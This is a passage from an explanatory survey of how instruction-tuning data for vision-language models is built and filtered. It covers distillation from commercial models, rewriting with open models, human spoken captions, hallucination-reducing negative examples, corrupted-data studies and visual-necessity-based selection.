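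All LVIS images come from COCO, so the two kinds of teacher sometimes worked on the same photograph. For one photograph of a child eating at a table, LLaVA-Instruct has questions about whether the child is a boy or a girl and what she is doing. LVIS-Instruct4V has an instruction to describe how the objects are arranged around the child, and the response describes a plate in front of her, a wineglass to her left and a vase of flowers further to the left. Across the whole of LVIS-Instruct4V, words for colour, position, shape and similar details appear more often per example than in LLaVA-Instruct.

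Wang and colleagues then trained LLaVA-1.5 on their conversations instead of LLaVA-Instruct and kept the rest of the training the same. The table shows the results for the larger of the two models, with 13 billion parameters.

| Test | With LLaVA-Instruct | With LVIS-Instruct4V |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Bench (open-ended answers) | 70.7 | 76.7 |
| MM-Vet (mixed skills, open-ended answers) | 35.4 | 40.2 |
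| POPE (hallucinated objects) | 85.9 | 85.3 |
| ScienceQA (questions with images) | 71.6 | 69.0 |

The open-ended answers improved, but the experiment doesn't show how much of this came from seeing the images, because GPT-4V was also a newer model than the one behind LLaVA-Instruct and worked from richer labels. The POPE score did not rise, and in the smaller model it fell from 85.9 to 84.0. This is a little surprising, since one would expect a teacher that sees the picture to invent fewer objects and to train the student to do the same.

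Other builders used GPT-4V mainly to write long captions. The best-known result is ShareGPT4V, also from 2023, which Deitke and colleagues describe as a large set of detailed captions that many later open models were trained on. Such data is rich and quick to produce. Its main drawback is that the new model has no other source for anything GPT-4V overlooks or misreads.

### Rewriting old answers with open models

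The large academic datasets could still be useful if their one-word answers came with explanations. *MAmmoTH-VL* (Guo, Zheng et al., 2024) added these explanations without using a commercial model and produced about 12 million examples.

MAmmoTH-VL started with 153 public datasets and reviewed 1,000 random items from each. It kept 58 datasets unchanged because their responses were already detailed and accurate, and dropped 35 that were too vague to improve. The other 60 had short but usable answers, which open models rewrote. Llama 3, a text-only model, turned captions into questions and answers. For all other data, the vision-language model InternVL2 received the image with the original question and answer and wrote a fuller version. The prompts for text-reading data included an instruction not to reveal too much of the image in the questions, since that would make the examples too easy.

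In one successful rewrite, the original item asks for an angle in a four-sided figure and gives only the answer, 61. The diagram labels the four angles x, 2x − 16, 2x and x + 10. The rewritten response explains that the angles add up to 360 degrees, so 6x − 6 = 360 and x = 61. A model trained on this version can learn the method as well as the answer.

The typical defect is reasoning altered to fit a known answer. In another geometry item, the correct answer is 42 degrees. The rewritten response wrongly treats two equal angles as adding up to 180 degrees and gets 180 − 68 − 110, which is 2, but still gives 42 as the answer. This item would pass a check of the final answer alone, and training on it rewards the model for false steps.

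Rewriting can also introduce content unrelated to the image. From a caption about a smartphone armband, Llama 3 wrote a question about the product's sales outlook, although nothing in the image bears on sales or pricing. The response includes a forecast of 33,100 units sold at $29.99 and quarterly revenue of about $348,000, roughly a third of what that volume and price imply.

Guo and colleagues filtered out bad rewrites by showing each one to InternVL2 with its image and asking whether it was relevant, consistent and accurate. They assumed that a model is better at checking an answer than at writing one. In a trial on 60 items, the model's judgments agreed with people's about as well as the people agreed with each other, though the sample is small. The same model also wrote most of the rewrites, so if it misreads a number in a chart while writing, it may misread it again while checking.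 It rejected many more text-reading and chart items than mathematics or general questions.

In tests with a small model, training only on rewritten data gave better average results than training on the originals, and a mixture with 70% rewritten data did slightly better still. The size of the rewriter mattered most for charts and documents, where training on answers rewritten by models of around 7 billion parameters gave worse results than training on the originals.

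Rewriting was least useful where the original text was already good. Guo and colleagues had InternVL2 rate samples from before and after rewriting on a scale of 1 to 5. For TextVQA, a set of short questions about writing in photographs, the average score for relevance to the image rose from 4.1 to 4.5. For ShareGPT4V it fell from 4.2 to 3.7, even though InternVL2 was in effect grading its own work. ShareGPT4V's original text came from a commercial model stronger than the open one that rewrote it.

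### People who describe images aloud

Deitke and colleagues wanted data that did not depend on another VLM, so they paid people to annotate images. The PixMo collection they built for Molmo starts with captions. They asked annotators to describe the images aloud because people who type tend to mention only a few obvious things, long paragraphs are slow to write, and some people may paste in text from a commercial VLM.

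The images came from the web and covered about 70 topics, including street signs, memes, drawings and blurry photos. At first, three people each described an image aloud for at least 60 seconds. Later, one person spoke for at least 90 seconds, which was more efficient and just as good. Speakers were given seven questions to guide them, including what the text says, where the objects are, what is in the background and which subtle details they notice. Software transcribed the speech, and a text-only language model merged the transcripts for each image, or tidied up the transcript if there was only one. The recording was an "audio receipt", evidence that a person, not a VLM, had described the picture.

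Deitke and colleagues built a dataset of 712,000 images with captions that average 196 words, compared with 11 for COCO's. They used it mostly for pre-training, but the captions also support some of the instruction data.

To create each instruction example, an annotator chose an image and wrote a question about it. A text-only language model then drafted an answer using text that a program had read from the image and a caption from a model trained on the spoken descriptions. The annotator either accepted the draft or explained what was wrong and asked for another, repeating this until the answer was satisfactory. This produced 162,000 question-answer pairs on 73,000 images. Removing these examples barely changed Molmo's benchmark average but made people like its answers less.

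In one of these examples, someone asks what kind of back brake a motorcycle has. The response identifies a drum brake, describes where it attaches to the rear wheel and adds that the design is less common on modern high-performance motorcycles. In another, someone asks what kind of doughnut a picture shows. The response is that it's cinnamon sugar and that the topping isn't cheese. The question didn't mention cheese, so this may be left over from an earlier draft that the annotator corrected.

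That would be a typical but mild flaw of the method. The annotator's limited knowledge is a more serious problem. An annotator can easily see that a drum brake is not a doughnut, but may not know whether the model's remark about modern motorcycles is true. Fluent but false background information can therefore end up in the dataset even when someone has checked every answer.

PixMo also contains 2.3 million questions whose answers are points on the image. Annotators clicked on every instance of something they had described, which is much faster than drawing a box around each one. The model learned to count by pointing to each object in turn.

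Clark and colleagues adapted the basic method to video for Molmo2. Annotators described short clips aloud, corrected the transcripts and then summarised the whole video. The older Molmo added details from individual frames that people might have missed, and a language model merged everything into one caption. The captions are therefore no longer purely human descriptions, and the older Molmo could pass on its mistakes through them. They average 924 words and cover 104,000 videos.

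Annotators also wrote 140,000 questions about videos. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial model from Anthropic, drafted the answers from captions that an early version of Molmo2 had written, and the annotators accepted or revised the drafts as before. The team removed questions that ask for a count because it wanted Molmo2 to answer those by pointing.

Much of Molmo2's new data involved no annotators. A model trained on the human descriptions captioned 200,000 videos scene by scene, and a language model wrote a million question-answer pairs from those captions. LLaVA used the same method, but Molmo2's captions come from its developers' own model and are much more detailed.

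### Merged collections and current practice

Most builders now download public datasets, convert them to one format and train on the combination, as Guo and colleagues did with 153 sources. This is the cheapest way to cover many skills.

Merging datasets adds new text but can add far fewer new images than their totals suggest. LLaVA-Instruct and LVIS-Instruct4V, for example, both use COCO images, and the sources that Guo and colleagues rewrote include four versions of ShareGPT4V. Merging also makes it hard to tell who wrote an example, because a response may have passed through several datasets and a rewriting model. Another risk is overlap with test data, so Clark and colleagues compared frames from one of their video sources with those of a public test set and removed any video with a nearly identical frame.

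Most of the datasets described so far are now history. GPT-4 wrote LLaVA-Instruct in 2023, and current models can write better dialogues from the image itself. The methods have lasted longer than the datasets. Molmo2's recipe, from January 2026, combines nearly all of them:

| Kind of data | Datasets | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Captions and long answers | 6 | 1.2 million |
| Short-answer and multiple-choice questions about images | 32 | 2.4 million |
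| The same for video | 32 | 2.4 million |
| Pointing in images | 4 | 1.1 million |
| Pointing in video | 7 | 0.37 million |
| Tracking objects in video | 22 | 0.80 million |
| Text only | 1 | 0.99 million |

The first row holds human questions with model-drafted answers, from both PixMo and Molmo2. The second row has charts and documents drawn by programs, but it still includes VQA v2.0, a labelled dataset from 2017. Other developers may well build their datasets differently.

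### What a new model inherits from a commercial one

Distillation means training a model on the responses of another model, called the teacher. The new model picks up some of the teacher's abilities, but also its style, errors and gaps. How much it can pick up depends on what the teacher contributed to the data and whether anyone corrected those contributions.

| Dataset | What the response writer had to work from | Who checked the responses | Part played by commercial models |
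|---|---|---|---|
| Vision-Flan | Existing labels for each image | Researchers, task by task | None in the main dataset |
| LLaVA-Instruct | Captions and boxes | No one | GPT-4 wrote the responses |
| LVIS-Instruct4V | The image and boxes | No separate check reported | GPT-4V wrote the responses |
| MAmmoTH-VL | The image or a caption, with the old answer | The VLM that did most of the rewriting | Indirect, through some of the sources |
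| PixMo questions | A caption and any text in the image | An annotator looking at the image | Text-only models helped with parts of PixMo |
| Molmo2 video questions | A caption from an early Molmo2 model | An annotator | Claude Sonnet 4.5 drafted the answers |

Deitke and colleagues object to distillation mainly because, if every strong open model depends on a commercial VLM, nobody outside a few companies learns how to build a good one from scratch. Guo and colleagues also cite the cost of querying commercial models and problems with licences. A student model also rarely learns to do what its teacher cannot. In the clock test, LLaVA-OneVision, an open model trained partly on data from commercial VLMs, read 5.7% of the clocks correctly, and data from GPT-4o could hardly have improved that score.

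What should count as distillation is less obvious. Deitke and colleagues call a model distilled when its training data includes text or images from a proprietary VLM. By that standard, LLaVA-OneVision is distilled but LLaVA-1.5 is open. GPT-4 wrote much of LLaVA-1.5's instruction data, but it worked from text alone. They argue that building a VLM with the help of another VLM is circular and can never lead to a fully open system, whereas a closed language model is a temporary convenience that builders can replace once open ones are good enough.

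This reasoning holds for visual knowledge. Claude Sonnet 4.5 can accept images, but Clark and colleagues gave it only captions, so Molmo2 could not learn from it what a video shows. Claude could still influence how Molmo2 phrases an answer, how much it explains and which background facts it adds. The Vision-Flan experiment suggests that such habits transfer easily, since 1,000 examples were enough to change how a model answered. Using open models doesn't remove the influence of commercial ones, because the datasets that Guo and colleagues rewrote include captions from GPT-4V, and an open rewriter may itself have learned from commercial models.

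It is unclear whether human descriptions make a better model than machine-written ones. Deitke and colleagues replaced the spoken captions in their PixMo dataset with captioned images from ShareGPT4V and a similar GPT-4o dataset. Caption quality and the benchmark average both fell, even with roughly the same number of images. But both measures were strong when they trained on GPT-4o's captions of PixMo's own images. They suspect that PixMo's advantage came partly from its more varied images, and that GPT-4o had become better at describing them. On this evidence, a builder who cares only about performance could choose the images carefully and have a commercial model write the captions. The stronger argument for paying people to describe images is that the resulting model doesn't depend on someone else's model.

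## Examples that are wrong or that do not need the image

An instruction example can be defective in two ways. The response can describe the image incorrectly, such as by calling a black car red. It can also be correct but so easy to guess that the image adds nothing, such as answering "green" when asked what colour the grass is. The training loss penalises neither defect. A check for accuracy will miss the "green" answer, and a check for answers that can be guessed without the image can easily miss the "red" one.

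### Responses that are false to the image

The survey *Hallucination of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) sorts hallucinations about objects into three types: naming an object that isn't there, giving a real object the wrong colour, number or other attribute, and getting the relationship between real objects wrong. Leaving something out is a lesser fault. In a captioning contest the survey cites, human judges cared more about correctness than about specific detail.

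Bai and colleagues trace hallucinations partly to the examples that models learn from. Other hallucinations have little to do with instruction data. The vision encoder may misread the picture, or a language model that has learned that bananas are yellow may describe a red one as yellow.

Some examples are wrong because the teacher model that wrote them could not see the image. The version of GPT-4 that wrote LLaVA's instruction data, for instance, had to guess at details missing from the captions. A model trained on those guesses learns to state similar details with the same confidence.

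Researchers disagree about how much detail training text should include. Some think it says too little about positions, attributes and minor objects, so models never learn to connect those words to the image. Others think it contains more detail than the model can make out. Suppose a reference response correctly names the brand on a yogurt pot, but the image encoder doesn't preserve enough detail to read the label. The model can then lower the loss only by guessing the brand, so training teaches it to guess.

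Models also learn which objects tend to appear together. If most training photographs of fridges also show a microwave, a model may report a microwave in a kitchen that has none. Every response in the dataset could be accurate, so checking examples one at a time would not reveal the problem.

### Datasets that teach a model to say yes

Liu and colleagues showed LLaVA a photograph of a full fridge and asked whether it contained strawberry-flavoured yogurt. The fridge held a box of strawberries and three yogurts, and LLaVA answered yes. The researchers' notes on the photograph list one yogurt as non-fat, one as blueberry and the third as unknown, so nothing in the picture supported the answer. They suggested that LLaVA sometimes processes an image as a "bag of patches", detecting the strawberries and the yogurt but not how they relate.

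Another possible explanation is the training data. Questions in early instruction datasets were nearly always about things in the picture, so a model could learn that agreeing was safe. One photograph can't show which explanation is right, but LLaVA's results on POPE suggest a habit of agreeing. POPE asks whether a named object is in an image, and half of the objects it names are absent. The 13-billion-parameter LLaVA got 50% right on all three versions of the test, which is what a model would score by answering yes every time.

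*Mitigating Hallucination in Large Multi-Modal Models via Robust Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reported those scores and introduced LRV-Instruction, a dataset of 400,000 items across 16 tasks, to correct the habit. GPT-4 wrote the items without seeing the images, but it worked from more detailed text than LLaVA's captions, typically descriptions of 21 regions per image. The researchers told it to keep answers under 30 words, because longer ones tended to be less faithful to the image, and they removed questions about facial expressions, which the descriptions didn't cover.

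The dataset combines ordinary instructions with negative ones, which contain a mistake that the response should point out. The table shows how well mPLUG-Owl, a VLM from 2023, handled each kind before and after training on LRV-Instruction. GPT-4 rated the accuracy of the model's answers from 0 to 10.

| Negative instruction | Example of the mistake | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object that isn't there | A hot-air balloon in a picture without one | 4.20 | 8.90 |
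| Real object, wrong attribute | A woman in clothes of the wrong colour | 2.46 | 6.50 |
| Wrong background knowledge | A changed name, date or event | 2.57 | 6.25 |

GPT-4 had written the training data, supplied most of the test and graded the answers, so these scores could partly reflect a shared style. But scores on other tests also improved. On MME, a benchmark with human-written questions, mPLUG-Owl's accuracy rose from 55% to 78% where the right answer was no and from 62% to 69% where it was yes. Its POPE accuracy rose from 52% to 86% when the absent objects were chosen at random, but only from 60% to 65% when they were things that often appear alongside the objects in the picture. Negative instructions seem to have reduced the model's general tendency to answer yes much more than its tendency to report objects that usually appear together, such as a microwave near a fridge.

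The researchers also varied the ratio of positive to negative examples and tested each model on yes-or-no instructions. With positive examples alone, the model got fewer than 10% of the negative test items right. At two positive examples to one negative, it got 95% of the positive items right but only between 50% and 60% of the negative ones. An even balance was the best compromise, with 92% of the positive items right and between 80% and 90% of the negative ones. With negative examples alone, accuracy on the positive items fell to 10%, because the model had learned to say no.

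The dataset built to reduce hallucination also contained errors. Ten expert annotators checked 500 of its items and judged 91% of the instructions suitable for their images and 85% of the responses acceptable. If that sample is representative, about one in seven responses in the dataset was unacceptable.

### Checking descriptions, inferences and facts separately

A single quality score doesn't show what is wrong with a response. For example, the sentence "A white Bauhaus lamp makes the room feel cosy" describes something visible (a white lamp), makes a factual claim that depends on outside knowledge (the lamp is Bauhaus) and draws an inference (the room feels cosy). Any one of these could be wrong while the others are right.

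*Evian* (Jia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) checks these parts separately. A large text-only model marks the inferences and factual claims in each response, then removes or rewrites them to leave a plain description. A smaller VLM then scores, from 1 to 5, how well the description matches the image, how well the inferences follow from what is visible, and how well the factual claims agree with the VLM's own knowledge. The overall score is the average of the three.

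To test the method, the researchers built a benchmark of 300,000 items from eight public datasets and used a language model to insert a defect into 250,000 of them. The 14 types of defect included wrong colours, invented objects, hasty conclusions and landmarks placed in the wrong city. The procedure favoured factual and logical errors because they are rare in ordinary data. If an item contained both outside knowledge and reasoning, it had an 80% chance of receiving a factual error, 12% a logical error and 8% a visual error.

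Evian gave 92.3% of the clean items at least 3 out of 5, while scores for the damaged ones clustered around 3. A randomly chosen clean item outscored a randomly chosen damaged one about 86% of the time. This probably overstates how well Evian detects the defects themselves. The clean items had already passed another quality filter, SCALE, while the damaged ones began as a random sample. The two groups may therefore have differed before anyone added errors.

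The scoring rule also undervalues plain answers. A response with no inference gets 2 for logic by default, and one with no factual claim gets 2 for facts. A flawless description with neither therefore averages (5 + 2 + 2) / 3 = 3, which is where the damaged items cluster. Evian's score reflects both whether a response is correct and how much it reasons and explains.

Jia and colleagues then trained a small Qwen model on different selections from the benchmark and averaged its scores on six tests:

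| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| 10,000 random items | 63.18 |
| All 300,000 items, most of them damaged | 63.77 |
| 10,000 items that the same small VLM picked with a single score | 66.34 |
| 10,000 items that SCALE picked | 67.41 |
| 10,000 items that Evian picked | 70.20 |
| The 300,000 original items, with no planted defects | 70.07 |

Splitting the responses into parts helped, since the same VLM chose worse examples when it gave each response one overall score. The model trained on Evian's 10,000 examples matched the model trained on the full, undamaged original collection overall, using a thirtieth of the data, but the full-collection model did better on four of the six tests.

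The researchers conclude that logical coherence matters most, because leaving out that score cut the average to 57.27, well below random selection. Yet leaving out both the logic and fact scores, so that only the visual description was judged, gave 65.36. The very low figure may therefore reflect the examples that the fact score favours when no logic score balances it, more than the importance of logic itself. Judging only the visual description also gave a POPE score of 68.56, compared with 75.50 for random selection, so picking the most visually faithful responses produced a model that was worse at telling which objects were present.

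### What happens when most of the answers are wrong

Evian's benchmark shows that planted errors are harmful, but not what they change inside a model. Gou, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Corrupted but Not Broken* by corrupting part of LLaVA-1.5's training data. They had GPT-4o replace correct responses with wrong ones that would look plausible to anyone who couldn't see the image. Three giraffes became two, a lobster sandwich became a turkey sandwich, and a sign reading "British tennis" became "French tennis".

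They trained a model with LLaVA-1.5's recipe, using Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters as the language model, and averaged its scores on 11 tests.

| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| 100,000 clean examples | 61.7 |
| 40,000 clean examples | 59.3 |
| 100,000 examples, 60% of them corrupted | 39.1 |
| The same corrupted data, with 1.4% of the model's parameters then disabled | 57.1 |

Corrupting 60,000 examples lowered performance by 22.6 points, compared with 2.4 points for removing them. Most of the drop therefore came from the wrong answers rather than the loss of correct ones.

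In a run with 50% corruption, accuracy on POPE's yes-or-no questions fell from 84.3% to 62.9%, but accuracy on MMBench, a multiple-choice test, fell only from 66.9% to 63.8%. The number of possible wrong answers may explain much of this difference. A yes-or-no question has only one, so at 50% corruption half the training examples give the wrong answer, and at 60% most of them do. With four options, 60% corruption still leaves 40% of the examples with the correct option, while the rest are divided among three wrong ones.

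Gou and colleagues also tried corrupting only some kinds of task. When the short-answer training questions were clean, the model did about as well on short-answer tests as one trained entirely on clean data, even though most of its training examples were corrupted. The same held for multiple-choice questions and for conversations. The researchers inferred that the model could still find the right answer but had picked up a habit of giving wrong ones.

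To test this idea, they looked for the parameters behind the habit. They estimated each parameter's influence by multiplying its value by the gradient of the loss, which approximates how much the loss would change if the parameter were set to zero. They took the 20% of parameters with the most influence on corrupted examples and excluded any that were also in the top 22% for clean examples, which left 1.4% of the model's parameters. Setting these to zero raised the average score from 39.1 to 57.1, closing about four-fifths of the gap to the clean model.

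This is good evidence that the damage was shallow, but it isn't a practical repair. Finding the parameters required a second model trained only on clean data, along with 1,000 clean and 1,000 corrupted examples labelled as such. A team that already had a clean model would have little reason to fix the damaged one.

Further training on clean data is easier to apply. Even 20,000 clean examples improved every corrupted model in the study, and with more examples the scores approached those of a model trained without corrupted data. But clean examples are hard to find when the dataset doesn't mark them.

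The researchers used the model trained on corrupted data to find the clean examples. They gave it each image, question and response, asked whether the response was correct, and kept the examples it was most confident were correct. On a dataset in which half of the responses were wrong, they set the cut-off to recover a quarter of the clean examples, and over 90% of the examples kept were clean. Oddly, models trained on some corrupted data did this better than a model trained only on clean data.

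Their explanation uses Bayes' theorem. If c is the share of corrupted examples, then:

p(response is correct) = 1 − c × p(response, if the answer is wrong) / p(response)

Suppose half of all responses are wrong (c = 0.5), and a model gives a response a probability of 0.09 when asked for a wrong answer and 0.05 over right and wrong answers together. The chance that the response is correct is then 1 − 0.5 × (0.09 / 0.05), or 0.1. To reason this way, a model needs some idea of what wrong answers look like, which it has little chance to learn from clean data. After training with just 10% corruption, models gave the corrupted responses a much higher probability when asked for an incorrect answer, while the ordinary probability of those responses rose only slightly. Heavier corruption narrowed the gap again.

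Together, the two steps raised the score of a model trained on 50% corrupted data from 49.1 to 60.2, compared with 61.7 for the clean model. A more familiar method discards the examples to which a model assigns the lowest probability, on the theory that errors are improbable. When this method was used after training to choose examples for the repair, the score reached only 54.7, because training on wrong answers makes them more probable. Three methods that discard low-probability examples during training scored slightly below the untreated model.

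These results may not extend to other kinds of error or other models. GPT-4o made every error in response to the same prompt, including the examples the models learned to spot, so the models may have learned GPT-4o's habits as much as the difference between true and false. All the experiments used LLaVA-1.5's recipe, with language models of at most 8 billion parameters. Asking the damaged model to check its own data did not work for the smallest model, which had half a billion parameters. The errors were also scattered at random, whereas a teacher that can't see the image may make errors that lean in one direction, for example towards the most common suitcase colour, and the model could find these harder to recognise. Deliberate corruption by an attacker is a separate problem.

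### Responses that can be predicted without the image

Visual necessity measures how much harder a response is to predict when the image is withheld:

visual necessity = loss without the image − loss with the image

Both losses cover the same response tokens, and researchers average them over the length of the response so that long answers don't score higher just for being long. The table gives three invented examples with one-token answers, so each loss is the negative logarithm of one probability.

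| Question and reference answer | Probability without image | Probability with image | Loss without image | Loss with image | Visual necessity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What colour is the umbrella? "Red" | 0.10 | 0.80 | 2.30 | 0.22 | 2.08 |
| What colour is the grass? "Green" | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Is this outdoors? "Yes" (the photo shows a bedroom) | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.51 | 1.90 | −1.39 |

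The umbrella question has a high score because the image makes the answer eight times as probable. The grass question scores close to zero. The bedroom question has a negative score because the image makes the reference answer less probable, which suggests that the answer may be wrong. The measure can therefore also be used to find some examples with wrong answers.

Dong, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *VisNec*, found cases of each kind. An item that scored −1.21 had "Yes" as the answer to whether an indoor scene was outdoors, and gave the position of a woman who wasn't in the picture. One that scored 3.47 required descriptions of regions identified only by their coordinates, which nobody could provide without the image. An item that scored 0.21 was a question about whether a cow's horn was large or small. A person would have to see the cow to answer without guessing, so a low score means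 that a particular model could guess the answer, not necessarily that the question is unrelated to the picture.

*Focusing Where Vision Matters* (Lee and Hwang, 2026) defines a related measure, visual information gain, as the logarithm of a ratio of perplexities. Because perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, this works out to the same subtraction. The main difference is that Dong and colleagues block the model from using the image vectors at all, while Lee and Hwang give it a heavily blurred copy of the image.

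To check that the measure responds to the image, Lee and Hwang changed the picture and kept the text. Their reference answer described a white cat on the floor next to its bowl. The gain was 0.92 with a matching photograph, 0.41 with a cat of another colour and −0.52 with a dog.

The gain from the image also varies by token. In LLaVA-1.5's instruction data, the image reduced the loss by 6.08 for "black" and 5.99 for "lying", but only 0.03 for "a" and 0.01 for "of". A long answer can therefore have a low average gain even if it contains a few words that depend entirely on the image.

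Tests also contain questions that can be answered without the image. Liu and colleagues gave ScienceQA's multiple-choice questions to a version of GPT-4 that could not process images. It still got 70.8% of the questions with pictures right, compared with LLaVA's 88.0%. Some of its correct answers were lucky guesses, but Liu and colleagues noted that some of the questions didn't need their images. A model could do well on such questions without learning to interpret images.

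### Training on the examples that need the image most

Dong and colleagues used visual necessity scores to choose training data. They grouped questions by meaning into 20 clusters, dropped every example with a score of zero or below, and kept the highest-scoring ones in each cluster until they had 15% of the dataset. They selected within clusters so that tasks with naturally high scores, such as describing a region from its coordinates, would not crowd out everything else.

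The table gives each model's average on ten benchmarks as a percentage of what the same model scored after training on the full dataset.

| Model | Dataset | Random 15% | VisNec's 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | LLaVA-1.5's data (665,000 examples) | 94.2% | 100.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | A version of Vision-Flan (186,000 examples) | 96.7% | 115.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | LLaVA-1.5's data | 98.8% | 103.8% |
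| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | LLaVA-1.5's data | 98.7% | 104.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | LLaVA-1.5's data | 97.9% | 102.4% |

VisNec beat random selection in every comparison. Scoring the examples and training LLaVA-1.5 on the selection took 23 GPU-hours, compared with 76 for training on the full dataset. But randomly dropping 85% of the data lowered benchmark performance by only 1% to 6%, so much of the data in these datasets adds little to benchmark scores, regardless of how much it depends on the image.

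Subtracting one loss from the other mattered. Dong and colleagues got 95.6% when they ranked examples only by the loss without the image, and 94.0%, no better than chance, when they ranked them only by the loss with the image. An example can be hard to predict because the picture contains the answer or because the answer is badly worded or wrong, and only the difference between the losses separates these cases.

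Most of the gain behind Vision-Flan's 115.8% came from a few tests. ScienceQA rose from 55.6 to 74.5, TextVQA, which covers text in photographs, from 38.3 to 51.6, and GQA, which asks about everyday scenes, from 46.0 to 57.1. POPE, which tests for hallucinated objects, fell from 85.7 to 82.0. Dong and colleagues take the overall result as evidence that much of the dataset is harmful, but if false examples had been the main problem, one might expect POPE to have risen too. The selection changed both the number of misleading examples and the kinds of question the model practised, and the comparison doesn't separate their effects.

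Lee and Hwang discarded less data but also filtered individual tokens. They kept the 70% of image examples with the highest gain, then computed the loss only on tokens whose gain passed the same threshold. The model still received the whole response as input, but was no longer trained to predict words such as "of". They left the text-only examples unchanged.

For LLaVA-1.5 with 7 billion parameters, this cut the tokens that counted towards the loss by 34%. The share of answers with hallucinations on MMHal, a set of 96 difficult questions, fell from 71.3% to 62.8%, and the share of captions that mentioned an object not in the image fell from 52.9% to 47.0%. POPE accuracy rose only from 87.1% to 87.5%. The larger LLaVA-1.5 improved on every test while learning from 79% fewer tokens. A newer 2-billion-parameter model, trained on a million of Guo and colleagues' rewritten examples, also improved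 on every test, mostly by one to three points.

Selecting whole examples did not produce these gains by itself. In a separate comparison on four of the tests, Lee and Hwang trained the smaller LLaVA-1.5 on selected examples without also selecting tokens. It scored higher than with the full data only on the two hallucination tests. On MMBench it scored 57.6, against 65.5 with the full data. Selecting tokens as well raised its MMBench score to 66.3.

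The two studies found different effects from removing data at random. When Lee and Hwang removed 30% of the data, the MMBench score fell by more than nine points. Dong and colleagues removed 85% of the same dataset, and the score fell by about three. Their fine-tuning method was lighter, which may explain some of the difference. Still, a gap that wide suggests that gains of one or two points on a single benchmark deserve little weight.

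### Whether low-necessity examples are useless

A text-only example has a visual necessity of zero, since there is no image to withhold. Yet Tu and colleagues trained VLMs on a mixture that was three-quarters text, and the models roughly matched the best vision scores of those trained on more image-heavy mixtures. Examples that need no image can evidently teach a model to follow instructions, and Lee and Hwang's decision to keep their text-only data suggests they saw some value in it too.

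Image examples with guessable answers can teach format and tone. Text-only examples can do the same without the hundreds of extra tokens that an image takes up, so they look like the better choice for teaching a model to keep to a word limit, for example. Image examples with guessable answers may also show the model that it can ignore the picture. Dong and colleagues describe such examples as harmless but of little use for learning to connect images with text.

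A low score can also be misleading. Visual necessity depends on the model that calculates it, and a model gains nothing from an image it can't interpret. For example, a model that can't read a clock face would assign the correct time about the same low probability with or without the picture, so Molmo's clock-reading examples would score near zero. A filter based on that model could remove the data that would teach it to read clocks. Lee and Hwang calculated their scores after training only the connector, when the model had seen few tasks besides captioning. Their filter kept 98% of a set of questions about the text on book covers but only 44% of GQA. They consider GQA's questions easier to answer from text alone, but some may have been too hard for the model at that stage.

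The score of an example also depends on the model's other training data. If every training question of the form "Is there a … in the picture?" has the answer yes, the model can learn to predict the answer with near certainty, and the image adds nothing. If half of the answers are no and the wording gives no clue, the best the model can do without the image is to give the correct answer a probability of 0.5. This is a loss of 0.69, which the image can reduce by up to the full amount. The balanced negative examples in LRV-Instruction may therefore have helped in two ways, by showing the model how to disagree and by making the old "yes" examples depend on the picture.

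A filter could also favour short labels over the long, helpful answers people want. Most words in an explanation follow from the words before them, so its average score is low even when a few crucial words depend on the picture. VisNec's results on LLaVA-Bench show no sign of this bias. A model trained on its selection from LLaVA-1.5's data scored 69.8, compared with 67.9 for one trained on the full dataset. But GPT-4 graded those answers, and benchmark scores can fail to reflect what people prefer, as they did with Molmo.

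A more direct test would replace low-necessity image examples with text-only versions of the same questions and answers, then have people compare the resulting models. If the model trained on the text-only versions did as well, the images were unnecessary, but if it did worse, they contributed something that a comparison of two losses doesn't capture.

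## Choosing and mixing examples

Visual necessity and similar scores rate one example at a time, but a model learns from a whole collection. Fifty thousand accurate questions about street scenes won't teach it to read an invoice, so builders also have to decide how many examples of each kind to use. *CLIVO* (2026) notes that large pools cover many tasks and response formats, but that this breadth doesn't make every example useful.

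Some researchers train only on a small, selected part of the available examples. Others combine as many sources as they can and focus on the balance between them. Teams on each side report that their approach produced the better model.

### How selection methods score examples

Data selection means choosing a subset of examples to train on, usually by scoring each one. Most scores measure difficulty, influence on test performance, diversity, or agreement between the parts of an example.

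A difficulty score is high when the model predicts the text poorly. Filters use this score because a model learns little from answers it can already predict. However, wrong answers are also hard to predict, so a filter that keeps the hardest examples may collect errors.

An influence score estimates how much training on one example would help with a particular test. It uses gradients, which list how the loss would change as each parameter rises. After one small training step on the example:

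change in test loss ≈ −step size × (training gradient · test gradient)

The dot means multiplying the matching entries of the two lists and adding the results. In an invented model with two parameters, a training gradient of (2, 1) and a test gradient of (1, −1) give 2 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 1, so a step size of 0.1 lowers the test loss by about 0.1. If the test gradient were (−1, 1), the product would be −1, and the same step would raise the loss by about 0.1.

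ICONS, a 2024 method, belongs to this family. *DICS* (Hong, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes it as using influence to find examples that help consistently, whereas the related method LESS picks data for specific target tasks.

Diversity methods turn each example into a vector and select examples whose vectors are spread out. Some group the examples into clusters and draw from each cluster. Farthest-point sampling repeatedly adds the example least like those already chosen.

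Agreement scores check whether the parts of an example belong together. CLIP-Score, the simplest, measures how well an image matches its text. Hong and colleagues' score has two parts. The first, a close relative of visual necessity, measures how much the image helps a model predict the response. The second measures how much the response helps it work out what the instruction was, with the image available throughout:

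image part = exp(loss on response without image − loss on response with image)

response part = exp(loss on instruction without response − loss on instruction with response)

score = the smaller of the two parts

A part equals 1 when the extra information makes no difference. All the values in the table are invented. The image values in the first two rows follow from the invented umbrella and grass probabilities used earlier to explain visual necessity.

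| Question and response | Image part | Response part | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| What colour is the umbrella? "Red" | 8.0 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| What colour is the grass? "Green" | 1.02 | 1.6 | 1.02 |
| What colour is the umbrella? "A woman is waiting for a bus" | 6.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The last response describes the picture but ignores the question, so nobody could guess the question from it. Taking the smaller value prevents a strong image part from making up for this.

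Hong and colleagues then select for diversity as well as score. To select 25% of a dataset, they take the best-scoring half and use farthest-point sampling to choose half of that. To select 85%, they keep the top 70% and sample half of what remains.

### Comparisons with random choice

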